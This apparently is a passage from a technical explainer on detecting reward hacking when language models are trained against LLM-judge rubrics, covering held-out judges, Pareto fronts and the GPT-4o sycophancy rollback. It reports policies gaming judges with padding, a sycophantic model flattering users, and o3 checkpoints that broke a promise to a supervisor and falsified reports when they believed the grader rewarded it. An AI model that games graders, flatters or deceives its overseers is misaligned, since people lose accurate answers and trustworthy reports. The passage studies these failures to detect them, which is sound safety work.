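A judge makes mistakes before any policy has learned to exploit them, and the 39% and 63% include those mistakes. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) avoids counting them by measuring only the rise in wrongly accepted answers since step 0. The rate can also rise because the policy is making fewer real improvements. If 40 new credits are wrong in every interval while the valid ones fall from 60 to 20, the rate goes from 40% to 67% even though wrong credits haven't increased. A team should therefore plot both counts beside the rate.

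The weak judge seemed acceptable before training. On the untrained policy's medical responses, it agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria and wrongly gave credit on only 10%. Its agreement with human experts' labels scored 76.3, where 100 is perfect agreement, compared with 80.2 for GPT-OSS-120B. The difference between these scores was little indication of how much the two training runs would differ.

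The panel members scored about 80 on the same medical labels, no better than GPT-OSS-120B. The panel may therefore have rejected some valid credits in the strong judge's runs, although this is less likely because all three judges had to reject a criterion. The human labels were also for responses from older GPT-4 models, not from the trained policies.

Results on HealthBench, an outside benchmark, support the panel's main finding. The medical policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that score. Each configuration had only one training run, so the exact steps could differ in another run.

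### Three ways a judge gives too much credit

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model explain each of the 53,447 wrong credits and sorted the explanations into three types.

- **Partial satisfaction (36%).** The criterion has several parts and the response meets only some of them. It might list two symptoms when the criterion asks for three.
- **Implied content (35%).** The judge credits something that the response never states. For example, it might infer a warning about drug interactions from general advice to be careful.
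- **Imprecise matching (29%).** The response covers the right topic or a related concept, but not the specific claim.

The weak judge gave credit wrongly about seven times as many times as the strong one, yet the proportions of each kind of error were nearly the same for both judges and changed little during training. This suggests some fixes to the rubric, such as splitting a two-part criterion into two. But a second judge may make the same kinds of error as the first, and when it does, their scores will agree.

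### A check that needs no outside judge

Grading 300 responses with a panel of three expensive models takes 900 calls at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities.

At each checkpoint, the researchers put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sampled ten responses per prompt. They then calculated how probable the policy found each response with the rubric and without it. If $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token, the gap is

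$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\ell(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt}) - \ell(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt and rubric})\big].$$

For example, a response might have an average log-probability of −0.9 per token without the rubric and −0.6 with it. Its gap is −0.3, so the rubric made a typical token about 1.35 times as probable. As the policy learns to meet the rubric without being shown it, the gap moves towards zero. If the policy only learns to fool the judge, there is no reason to expect its ordinary responses to become more like the ones it writes with the rubric in view.

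In both weak-judge runs, the gap stopped closing partway through training. In all four runs, its best point came within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The weak judge's score peaked at or near the end, so it gave no reason to stop early. The gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97 within each run, but rising curves tend to correlate anyway, so the matching turning points are better evidence than the correlations.

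The gap is informative only if the policy can already write good responses when it sees the rubric. The untrained medical policy could, since the panel gave it 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without it. For a task that the policy can't do even with instructions, a closing gap might mean only that it had learned to imitate its own poor attempts. The gap is also one number for the whole rubric. A team could try showing the policy only the safety criteria to get a gap for safety, but Mahmoud and colleagues tested only full rubrics.

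### When two judges move apart

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a sharper split between judges in runs without their proposed remedy of randomly omitting criteria from the reward. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same responses, using prompts and criteria that were not in the training data.

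On medical prompts from the hard part of HealthBench, both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science prompts, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Late in the run, the average reward on the training prompts was 98% in medicine and 95% in science, so the training curve could barely rise further.

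In nearly all the disagreements, the training judge was the more lenient one. At step 600, it accepted a criterion that the stronger judge rejected for 41.5% of the medical criteria, and the reverse happened for only 2.5%. Careless grading alone would probably have produced more mistaken rejections.

Two judges can give different scores without any exploitation, because one may be stricter. If $q_t$ is the true quality at step $t$ and the judges have fixed biases $a$ and $b$, their scores are $q_t + a$ and $q_t + b$. The difference is always $a - b$, and both curves rise or fall with quality. If one judge uses a narrower range of scores, the difference can grow, but neither a fixed bias nor a narrower range can make one curve fall while the other rises.

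A bias that changes with the policy can, and either judge may have it. In the following invented cases, quality moves in opposite directions but the scores are identical.

| | True quality | Training judge's bias | Training judge's score | Held-out judge's bias | Held-out judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy exploits the training judge | 0.60 → 0.50 | +0.10 → +0.30 | 0.70 → 0.80 | −0.10 → −0.10 | 0.50 → 0.40 |
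| Held-out judge dislikes a new style | 0.60 → 0.70 | +0.10 → +0.10 | 0.70 → 0.80 | −0.10 → −0.30 | 0.50 → 0.40 |

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the two curves can't rule out the second case, so they also looked at the responses. Late in training, these were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, which can satisfy a criterion about structure while adding little content. Every late science response also reached the length limit. These patterns make exploitation the more likely explanation, though no people rated the responses. The most direct way to decide between the two cases would be to have people rate a sample of responses from before and after the curves separate.

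Agreement between the judges can also mislead, because a policy may learn to fool both. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies with judges that reason before scoring. These policies scored very well with the held-out judge, gpt-oss-120b, and with GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark, by producing outputs that misled the judges. gpt-oss-120b was a poor independent check because the training judges had learned from its reasoning, but GPT-4.1 had no such role in the judges' training and still gave high scores.

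### Choosing what to hold out

A held-out evaluator can differ from the reward in its model, criteria, prompts or use of human raters. Each of these changes exposes different problems.

| What differs | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A judge from another model family | Criteria that the training judge credits wrongly | Errors that both judges make; gaps in the rubric |
| Criteria | Losses in qualities that the reward leaves out | Errors in judging the new criteria |
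| Prompts | Gains that don't carry over to new questions | Any bias that the judge shows on every prompt |
| Human raters | Errors common to language-model judges | Mistakes that people can't see; small changes, because ratings are few |

Mahmoud and colleagues' panel changed only the judge, so it could count credits given wrongly but couldn't detect the losses that appeared when judges worked without the rubric. The physicians' criteria in the ProRubric experiments exposed such a loss. If a team changes the judge, criteria and prompts together, it can tell from a falling score that something is wrong, but not which part of the reward is responsible. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by having the training judge grade responses to the new prompts as well.

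A larger judge isn't necessarily safer. Wang used each of three judges from different model families, all with seven or eight billion parameters, as the reward for the same small policy. Late in training, the judges accepted 47%, 76% and 89% of the policy's wrong answers.

For a reward with several attributes, the team should plot a held-out score for each attribute beside its training score. If the held-out and training scores diverge for safety but not for helpfulness, the team knows to inspect the safety judgements. Comparing only the held-out and training totals would not show which attribute had diverged.

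### How often to run it, and the cost

Evaluating a policy only at the end of a run can miss a decline. The medical policy trained with the weak judge still finished well above its starting score on HealthBench, and only the intermediate checkpoints showed that it had scored higher at step 200.

Yang and colleagues used their stronger judge only for evaluation because it cost about 20 times as much as the training judge. Suppose the training judge scores 1,024 responses per step, or 20,480 over 20 steps. Using the stronger judge to evaluate 1,000 responses once during those 20 steps would roughly double the judging bill. Evaluating 300 responses would add about 30%.

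Evaluating less often lowers the price further, but a sudden decline takes longer to show up. A reasonable compromise is to run a small evaluation every 20 to 50 steps and a larger one when the scores diverge or before the team chooses a checkpoint. People can rate a smaller sample, mainly to check whether the held-out judge still grades the policy's newest responses correctly.

Using the better judge as the reward may improve training, as GPT-OSS-120B did for Mahmoud and colleagues, but the team then needs a different held-out judge. Reasoning judges can also require a lot of compute when used as the reward. Liu and colleagues gave them as many GPUs as they used to train the policy.

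### How selection uses up independence

A held-out score also becomes inflated if the team repeatedly uses it to make decisions. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent error of 1.7 points. If the team picks the checkpoint with the highest score, that score will be about 3.2 points too high on average, because the checkpoints differ only in their errors. Keeping the best-scoring of 16 responses has the same effect. Aouad and colleagues compare reward optimisation to choosing among noisy scores, and trace part of their formula to earlier research on selection bias in data analysis.

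Using an evaluator to choose one of 20 checkpoints optimizes against it far less than training on its scores for thousands of updates would. But the team may also use the scores to set weights, rewrite the judge's instructions and decide which runs to continue. After enough of these decisions, the surviving policy is one that this evaluator happens to score highly, even though its scores never entered the reward.

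The team can keep luck in choosing a checkpoint from inflating the reported score by choosing on half of the held-out prompts and reporting the score on the other half. The score will still reflect the judge's preferences. If the judge favours long answers, the chosen checkpoint will tend to write long answers on the new prompts too. So the team needs one evaluator for decisions during the run and another, with a different judge or human raters, that it doesn't consult until the choice is final. The team could use the self-internalization gap to help decide when to stop without consulting the panel.

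### Policies that learn what graders want

Besides being shaped by selection, a capable model may represent the grader and act on what it expects the grader to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect from ordinary scores, because a model aiming for a high grade and one aiming to do the task behave identically when the grader rewards good work.

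The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards a behaviour $f$ and another party, such as the model's users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often the copies show the behaviour:

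$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants the opposite}).$$

They applied this to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that had no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but it needed the tool to finish a coding task. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late checkpoint the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

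A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. For harmless choices of coding style, the average gap over 14 evaluations also grew across four checkpoints, while gaps between parties other than the grader changed little. The growth was clear on short Python tasks but weaker and mixed on two other evaluations. The method worked fairly well on models that the researchers had trained to please a known party, but it often failed to identify the model trained to please users.

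These results come from one training run and mostly from coding, and they don't show how o3 behaved after safety training. But they weaken the assumption that a policy behaves the same way whether or not it expects a grade. If the policy can infer what a held-out judge rewards, it may meet those criteria during evaluation and behave differently elsewhere, and both the training and held-out scores will look good.

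Measuring the grader gap takes a lot of compute, since the coding-style test alone required 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would take much less, but models can recognise that as a test. In one case, a model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

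## Finding exploitation in qualities that nobody scores

A held-out judge detects only the losses in quality that its instructions lead it to check for. If neither the reward nor the held-out criteria cover flattery, a policy can become more flattering while every logged score rises. Candour is then an unmeasured quality, meaning that it matters to users but isn't scored by any reward component.

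### Why training can erode what it doesn't score

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about $L$ attributes of the world but gives a machine a goal that depends on only $J$ of them. The person's utility $U$ rises with every attribute. A constraint $C(s) \le 0$ limits which states $s$ are possible, and because $C$ also rises with every attribute, the attributes compete for the same resources. Each attribute has a minimum value. The machine increases the value of its goal as far as the constraint allows.

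By their first theorem, if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the goal is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the goal, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a content recommendation system with four attributes, which are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The goal includes only revenue and engagement quality. The table shows one possible path, assuming that no attribute can fall below zero, the system always uses all its resources, the two scored attributes stay equal to each other, and so do the two unscored ones.

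| Stage | Each scored attribute | Each unscored attribute | Goal | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| Best for the person | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Later | 6.5 | 2.8 | 13.0 | 18.6 |
| End | 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the person gains, because the scored attributes are low and easy to raise. Over the last stage, the goal rises by 1.1 while the two unscored attributes lose a total of 5.6. Someone tracking only the goal would see improvement throughout. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation, utility ended below its starting value whichever pair of attributes the goal included.

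The loss here is limited because no attribute can fall below zero. A second theorem covers unlimited losses. It requires that for every utility level $u$, the set of possible states with $U(s) \ge u$ is closed and bounded. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, if a missing attribute can fall far enough, optimising any fixed, incomplete goal eventually takes utility below any chosen level, whatever the algorithm. The condition usually holds when there are diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of resources spent on an attribute adds less utility than the one before.

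For a language model, the shared resource might be the length of a response or the reader's attention. Adding a paragraph to satisfy one more criterion can make the main advice harder to find. But the theorems describe the endpoint of optimisation, and preference training usually stops well before that, often with a KL penalty limiting how much the policy changes. They therefore indicate the direction in which training pushes the policy, but not how far it will move in a particular run.

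### The same problem in employment

Economists had studied this problem thirty years earlier. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) opens with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics argued for a fixed salary because they feared that teachers would drill the tested basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

Suppose a job has one task that the employer can measure and one that it can't. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, their formula for the best bonus rate on the measured task reduces to

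$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are how much the employer gains from a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. $C_{12}$ is how much the cost of further effort on one task rises with effort on the other, and $C_{22}$ is how quickly the cost of further effort on the unmeasured task rises as the worker does more of it.

Suppose extra effort on either task is worth 1. If the tasks compete for the worker's attention and $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is 0.6, the best bonus is 0.4. If work on one task makes the other easier and the ratio is −0.6, the best bonus is 1.6. If effort on one task fully displaces effort on the other, the ratio is 1 and the best bonus is zero. The formula can even give a negative bonus for a task the employer values.

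Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered a home contractor whose punctuality is measurable but whose attention to detail is not. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, and the contractor can shift effort freely between the two, the best contract is a fixed wage. That result depends on people doing some work without a bonus. A policy learns nothing from reinforcement learning without a reward, so a fixed wage has no equivalent in training. The nearest substitutes are a smaller weight on the measured attribute, a stronger KL penalty or fewer training steps, all of which also slow the improvement the team wanted.

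*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this result to AI and notes that the structure of the performance measure is unusually transparent in that setting. A team can read its own rubrics before a run and list the qualities the rubrics don't score.

### When unscored qualities improve

The bonus formula shows one way the warning can fail. Economists call tasks complements when effort on one makes the other easier, and substitutes when it makes the other harder. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) compares these links to the dependencies between dimensions of an AI system's output. If a policy learns to check its facts to raise its correctness score, it may also start admitting uncertainty, although no component rewards that.

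A policy may also start far from any limit. An untrained model that often misreads questions can become more helpful, relevant and concise by reading them properly. The constraint forces trade-offs only once these easy gains run out. A fall in an attribute also matters only if people would rather have kept it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that a state with every unscored attribute at its minimum isn't necessarily bad.

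Appropriateness rose during training on writing rubrics, which seems to have been a favourable case. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges compared the writing without a rubric and preferred the untrained model in only 0% and 1.4% of the pairs they could decide.

Choosing the right attributes can also keep training beneficial for a while. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility that it adds per unit of resources:

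$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}.$$

If the goal contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities, and the machine gives up an unscored attribute only to raise a scored one, then small improvements in the goal also raise utility. In the example, the sensitivity of an attribute at level $s_i$ is $1/(2s_i)$. At the start it is 0.25 for the scored attributes and 0.07 for the unscored ones, so the goal is well chosen. At the second stage, all four sensitivities are equal and the guarantee no longer holds. After that, the person should switch the goal to diversity and well-being.

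This is a reason to review the list of scored attributes during a run instead of setting it once at the start. But the person can change the list at the right time only if they can see how the unscored attributes are doing. Unless we assume the machine wastes nothing, the only plan that avoids a loss in the worst case is to turn the machine off immediately.

### Better with the rubric, worse without it

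Mahmoud and colleagues measured the exploitation rate by giving different judges the same rubrics. In a second experiment, the same panel of three judges worked without rubrics. On 500 prompts, they compared the untrained model with the final medical policy from the run that used the strong training judge.

The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On 304 of the 432 prompts where both methods produced a majority winner, the majority favoured the trained policy when judging with the rubrics and the untrained model when judging without them.

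The judges without rubrics also rated each response from 1 to 7. The last column gives the change in the same ratings on prompts from HealthBench, whose rubrics were not used in training. The changes come from unrounded ratings.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
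| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Mahmoud and colleagues still gave the judges criteria in the comparison without rubrics. They named the first five qualities in the table, told the judges to count false claims, and told them to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. In effect, they replaced a detailed rubric for each prompt with a general one that penalises padding and mistakes. The ratings still show losses that the training rubrics missed, but the preference for the untrained model might have been smaller with a more neutral question.

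To find out why the rubrics missed these losses, the researchers had a language model classify all 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts. Criteria that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight. Nearly half of the total weight went to criteria for specific statements, such as how plasma volume changes in pregnancy. Only 8.6% went to criteria that check for errors or forbid something, and 1.1% fitted neither group. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead. During training, the policy went from meeting 27.6% of the criteria that reward content to 42.5%, while its score on those that check for errors or forbid something slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%.

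Grouping these criteria by attribute would not have exposed the problem, because the curves for safety and correctness would both have gone up. The share of safety disclaimers that the policy included rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, yet the judges without rubrics rated its responses slightly less safe. The share of criteria met for verifying correctness rose from 36.2% to 39.1%, while rated correctness fell by 0.85.

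Responses also grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Across checkpoints, responses to the same prompt that met more of the criteria rewarding content tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with meeting these criteria (−0.01). Rated correctness may therefore have fallen largely because responses made more claims, with each claim about as reliable as before.

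These results are correlations. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy on rubrics with more penalties, which would have tested the explanation directly. All the judges were language models, which may share a bias against long answers, and each setting had only one training run. The overall rating did fall in all four of their main runs. It fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with the weak training judge, but by only 0.95 and 0.31 with the strong one, so a better judge helped even though it couldn't correct the rubric.

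The smaller losses on HealthBench support the researchers' explanation less than they may seem to. HealthBench's rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to faults, and the researchers call the smaller losses consistent with this better balance. But the policy never trained on those rubrics, and the judges who gave these ratings didn't see them. A more likely reason is that responses to HealthBench prompts grew only 1.7 times longer, versus 2.8 times for other prompts.

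### Missing criteria or added-up criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reproduces the reversal in medicine with a different policy and three training runs. When judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model in 66% of decided pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna chose it in 94%. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to criteria missing from the rubric, but *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to the weighted sum, which lets a policy make up for a missed decision with easier points.

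Neither explanation accounts for both experimental results. Grouping the medical criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Missing criteria can't explain that gain, because the grouping added none. Adding the general criterion about scope and suitability, with scores still summed the same way, recovered almost as much, which shows that the original rubric left something out.

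The added criterion worked mainly by discouraging extra material. 54% of the untrained model's answers failed it. The failure rate rose to 82% when the researchers inserted more terms from the rubric into those answers, but only to 57% when they instead deleted the most important sentence. The criterion was also noisy, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the failures among the unedited answers and found about half of them unjustified. Adding a catch-all criterion like this may reduce padding without making the policy more likely to give the essential advice.

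In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, omitting an attribute differs only in degree from giving it a small weight, since an omitted attribute has a weight of zero. If diversity and well-being instead get a weight of 0.1 each, against 1 for revenue and engagement, the state that maximizes the goal has them at 0.7. Utility is then 15.5, slightly better than the 14.1 with no weight at all and far from the possible 20. When a reward is a weighted sum, a small weight may therefore protect a quality little better than no weight, and faults that carry 8.6% of a rubric's weight may be nearly as open to exploitation as faults the rubric never mentions.

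Missing criteria are the more natural explanation for false claims and padding, which most of the rubrics hardly covered. The weighted sum better explains the loss of qualities that a rubric did include, such as a clear referral to emergency care. Even with both remedies in place, appropriateness stayed 11 points below its starting level, a loss that the two explanations together leave unexplained.

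Neither explains the results for writing. Adding correct and relevant material that no criterion had asked for raised the weighted sum by 18.9 points in writing, nearly as much as the 22.7 in medicine. The same edits made answers fail a test for redundancy more often in writing than in medicine. Yet training on the sum improved appropriateness in one subject and made it much worse in the other. Edit tests can show that padding raises a reward, but apparently not whether a policy will make its answers worse to increase that reward.

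### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a reward that combines many signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update it examines added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the primary reward signal,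 which had been limiting sycophancy.

A quality that nobody scores can depend on the score for another quality. When component scores are summed, adding a new one reduces the older ones' share of influence, even if their weights stay the same. If one of the older components was indirectly discouraging flattery, it now does so less, and there is no flattery curve to show the change.

OpenAI reports that its offline evaluations before release, especially those that tested behaviour, gave generally good results, and that the small group of users who tried the model in a live comparison seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a release focused on direct harm by malicious users. No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the release process.

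Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company weighed these impressions against the positive numbers and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The live comparison was not fully independent of the training reward, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used for the new reward signal. A policy that had learned to earn approval would likely do well in the comparison, much as the Love-trained versions of Meta's chatbot earned more hearts.

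OpenAI said only that each change may have played a part, and it published no weights, scores or controlled runs, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem came from the user ratings. In its first statement, quoted in the post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on its forum, the company said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A judge that reads one response at a time would have trouble detecting harm that develops over time.

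### Searching for losses without knowing what they are

After the rollback, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. These tests will catch the same failure if it recurs, but a team also needs ways to find losses in quality that it hasn't thought of.

One way to find this exploitation is to compare checkpoints without a rubric. A judge or a person sees a prompt with one unlabelled response from each checkpoint and chooses the better one. The judge should see every pair in both orders, and the team should count only the pairs where the choice stays the same. The question should name as few qualities as possible, because any list steers attention towards losses the team already suspects. With 200 counted pairs, the standard error of an even split is 3.5 percentage points, so a 57% preference for the earlier checkpoint would be borderline evidence of a loss.

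A judge can then compare the same pairs using the rubric. The most useful pairs to read are those where the later checkpoint wins under the rubric but loses in the open comparison. It is worth having people judge some of the pairs and using model judges from at least two families, since the two judges in the ProRubric experiments disagreed almost completely about science answers.

A preference doesn't show what changed, so a team can ask a judge to describe the main difference between two unlabelled responses in one sentence. Mahmoud and colleagues used a similar method to explain why their training judge wrongly gave credit. They told GPT-5.4 to leave out the medical topic and describe only the structure of the error, so that errors on different subjects could be compared. They then grouped the descriptions into types, and a smaller model sorted every case into one of those types or "other".

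Nobody has tested whether this method finds unmeasured losses, but adapting it is straightforward. Suppose many descriptions say that one response agrees with the user before giving any evidence. The team turns this into a yes-or-no question and has a judge answer it for unlabelled responses to new prompts. If the answer is yes for 18% of the later checkpoint's responses and 4% of the earlier one's, the difference is probably real. New prompts are needed because some of the dozens of candidate differences will look large by chance. As with counts of apparent reward hacking, comparing a checkpoint with itself shows how many false differences to expect.

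Counts are easier to collect than a judge's scores and don't depend on the judge's taste. A program can measure length and count headings, disclaimers, questions to the user, apologies and words of praise in every checkpoint's responses. The team can use changes in these measurements to choose which responses to read, though a change doesn't by itself mean the responses got worse.

Counting claims takes more work because a model has to extract and check each one. The team should report both the number of false claims and the share that are false, since a longer response with the same share is more likely to mislead someone. If each claim independently has a 10% chance of being false, a response with 10 claims has a 65% chance of containing at least one false claim, and a response with 25 claims has a 93% chance.

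How the team compares the counts also matters. When Mahmoud and colleagues pooled all prompts and checkpoints, meeting more criteria seemed either unrelated to false claims or linked to fewer of them. Hard prompts had both lower rubric scores and more errors, which hid the effect of training. The positive link between criteria met and false claims appeared only when they compared responses to the same prompt at different checkpoints.

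Expert reading can reveal problems that no one has turned into a question or a count. Its main limitation is how many responses people can read. If a fault affects 2% of responses, someone who reads 50 at random has a 64% chance of seeing it, and needs to read about 150 for a 95% chance. Choosing responses with unusually high rewards or large changes in length improves the odds, but makes the sample a poor guide to how common the fault is.

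Readers also have to recognise the fault. A single flattering reply may look merely friendly, so they should read some long conversations, including ones in which the user is wrong, upset or about to make a bad decision. It helps if readers write down their impressions before they see any scores. It also helps if the team decides beforehand what level of concern will delay a release, because otherwise it will usually trust a favourable score over a vague report that something feels off. After the rollback, OpenAI committed to blocking releases on qualitative evidence even when live tests look good.

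## Comparing checkpoints and training methods with Pareto fronts

Sometimes no checkpoint is best on every attribute. ProRubric, for example, ended with higher coverage but lower appropriateness than the untrained model. A checkpoint is on the Pareto front if no other checkpoint is better on at least one attribute and at least as good on the rest. The checkpoints on the front offer different trade-offs between attributes. Researchers also use fronts to compare training methods that can each produce many trade-offs.

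### Dominance and the front

Suppose a team has saved four checkpoints and scored them for helpfulness and safety.

| Checkpoint | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.72 | 0.68 |

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) gives the standard definition of dominance, under which one policy dominates another if it scores at least as high on every attribute and higher on at least one. C dominates D because it is more helpful and safer. The team has no reason to keep D if these two scores cover everything it cares about. None of A, B and C dominates another, so they form the Pareto front.

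The front shows only what one training procedure has reached in the checkpoints the team has tried. Another run might produce a checkpoint that dominates all three. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rewarded soups* that the true front is unknown in real applications, because better data or a better algorithm could always improve on any front found so far.

### Measuring a front by its area

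To compare methods that each produce several models, researchers often reduce a front to one number, its hypervolume. With two attributes, this is the area between the front and a reference point that marks poor performance. From the reference point (0.50, 0.50), checkpoint A covers a strip 0.10 wide and 0.40 high. B adds a strip 0.10 wide and 0.35 high, and C adds one 0.10 wide and 0.20 high:

$$0.10 \times 0.40 + 0.10 \times 0.35 + 0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.095.$$

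D adds nothing because its rectangle lies inside C's.

From (0.60, 0.60), the same three checkpoints cover only 0.035, and A contributes nothing because it is on the edge of the measured region. The choice of reference point can also change which method wins. Suppose one method produced only A and C, and another only B. From (0.50, 0.50), A and C cover 0.080 and B covers 0.070, so the method with two models wins.

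*Multi-Objective Population Based Training* (2023) uses a common rule for setting the reference point, which takes the worst value of each attribute on any of the fronts and subtracts a tenth of that attribute's range. This guarantees that every point on the fronts counts. Here the rule gives (0.58, 0.68), and now B covers 0.020 while A and C together cover only 0.008. Because this reference point is nearer, checkpoints that are weak on one attribute add little to the area covered.

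Under this rule, the winner can depend on which other methods are compared. Adding a third method whose only model scores 0.50 on both attributes would move the reference point to (0.47, 0.46), and A and C would be ahead again. A team should therefore fix the reference point before comparing methods, ideally at the lowest scores it would accept, and look at the plotted points as well as the area.

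### What a weighted sum cannot select

If helpfulness has weight $w$ and safety has weight $1-w$, the weighted sums for the three checkpoints on the front are

$$A: 0.90 - 0.30w, \qquad B: 0.85 - 0.15w, \qquad C: 0.70 + 0.10w.$$

Checkpoint A has the highest total when $w$ is below 0.33, B when it is between 0.33 and 0.60, and C when it is above 0.60, so every checkpoint on this front is best for some value of $w$.

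If we replace B with E, which scores 0.70 for helpfulness and 0.78 for safety, E is still on the front because A is less helpful and C is less safe. E's weighted sum is $0.78 - 0.08w$. E beats A only when $w$ is above 0.55 and beats C only when $w$ is below 0.44. No weight satisfies both conditions, so a weighted sum never selects E.

On a plot, the straight line from A to C passes through (0.70, 0.80), just above E. Choosing the highest weighted sum amounts to moving a straight line in from the far corner until it touches a point, and whatever the weights, it will touch A or C before E. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) explains that fixed weights can find only the parts of a front that bulge outwards. The same limit applies to training. A run that fully maximised a weighted sum would not end at E, although a real run might stop there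 on the way.

A team could also average 0.70 and 0.80, which is better than E's scores, by sending half of all prompts to A and half to C. But half of the users would then get the less safe model, so a team that wants the same level of safety for everyone could reasonably prefer E.

### Two early ways to produce a range of trade-offs

The direct way to trace a front is to train a separate policy for each set of weights, which takes a full run for every point. Rewarded Soups, the method of Rame and colleagues, needs only one run per reward. All the runs start from the same model, and the researchers then average the parameters of the trained networks:

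$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_1 + \lambda\,\theta_2 .$$

Each value of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 gives a new policy without further training. Averaging two networks could easily have produced one that did neither task well, but it works here, apparently because fine-tuning from a shared starting point leaves their parameters close together.

In one test, the researchers trained LLaMA-7B to summarise news with one reward model focused on completeness and another on factual accuracy. The averaged policies scored above the straight line between the two trained models, so they did better than switching between those models at random. They also came close to the front from many separate runs. On news, the area between the front and an ideal point (lower is better) was 0.367 for Rewarded Soups and 0.340 for separate runs. On Reddit posts, it was 1.176 for Rewarded Soups and 1.186 for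 separate runs. The same reward models supplied the training rewards and the scores.

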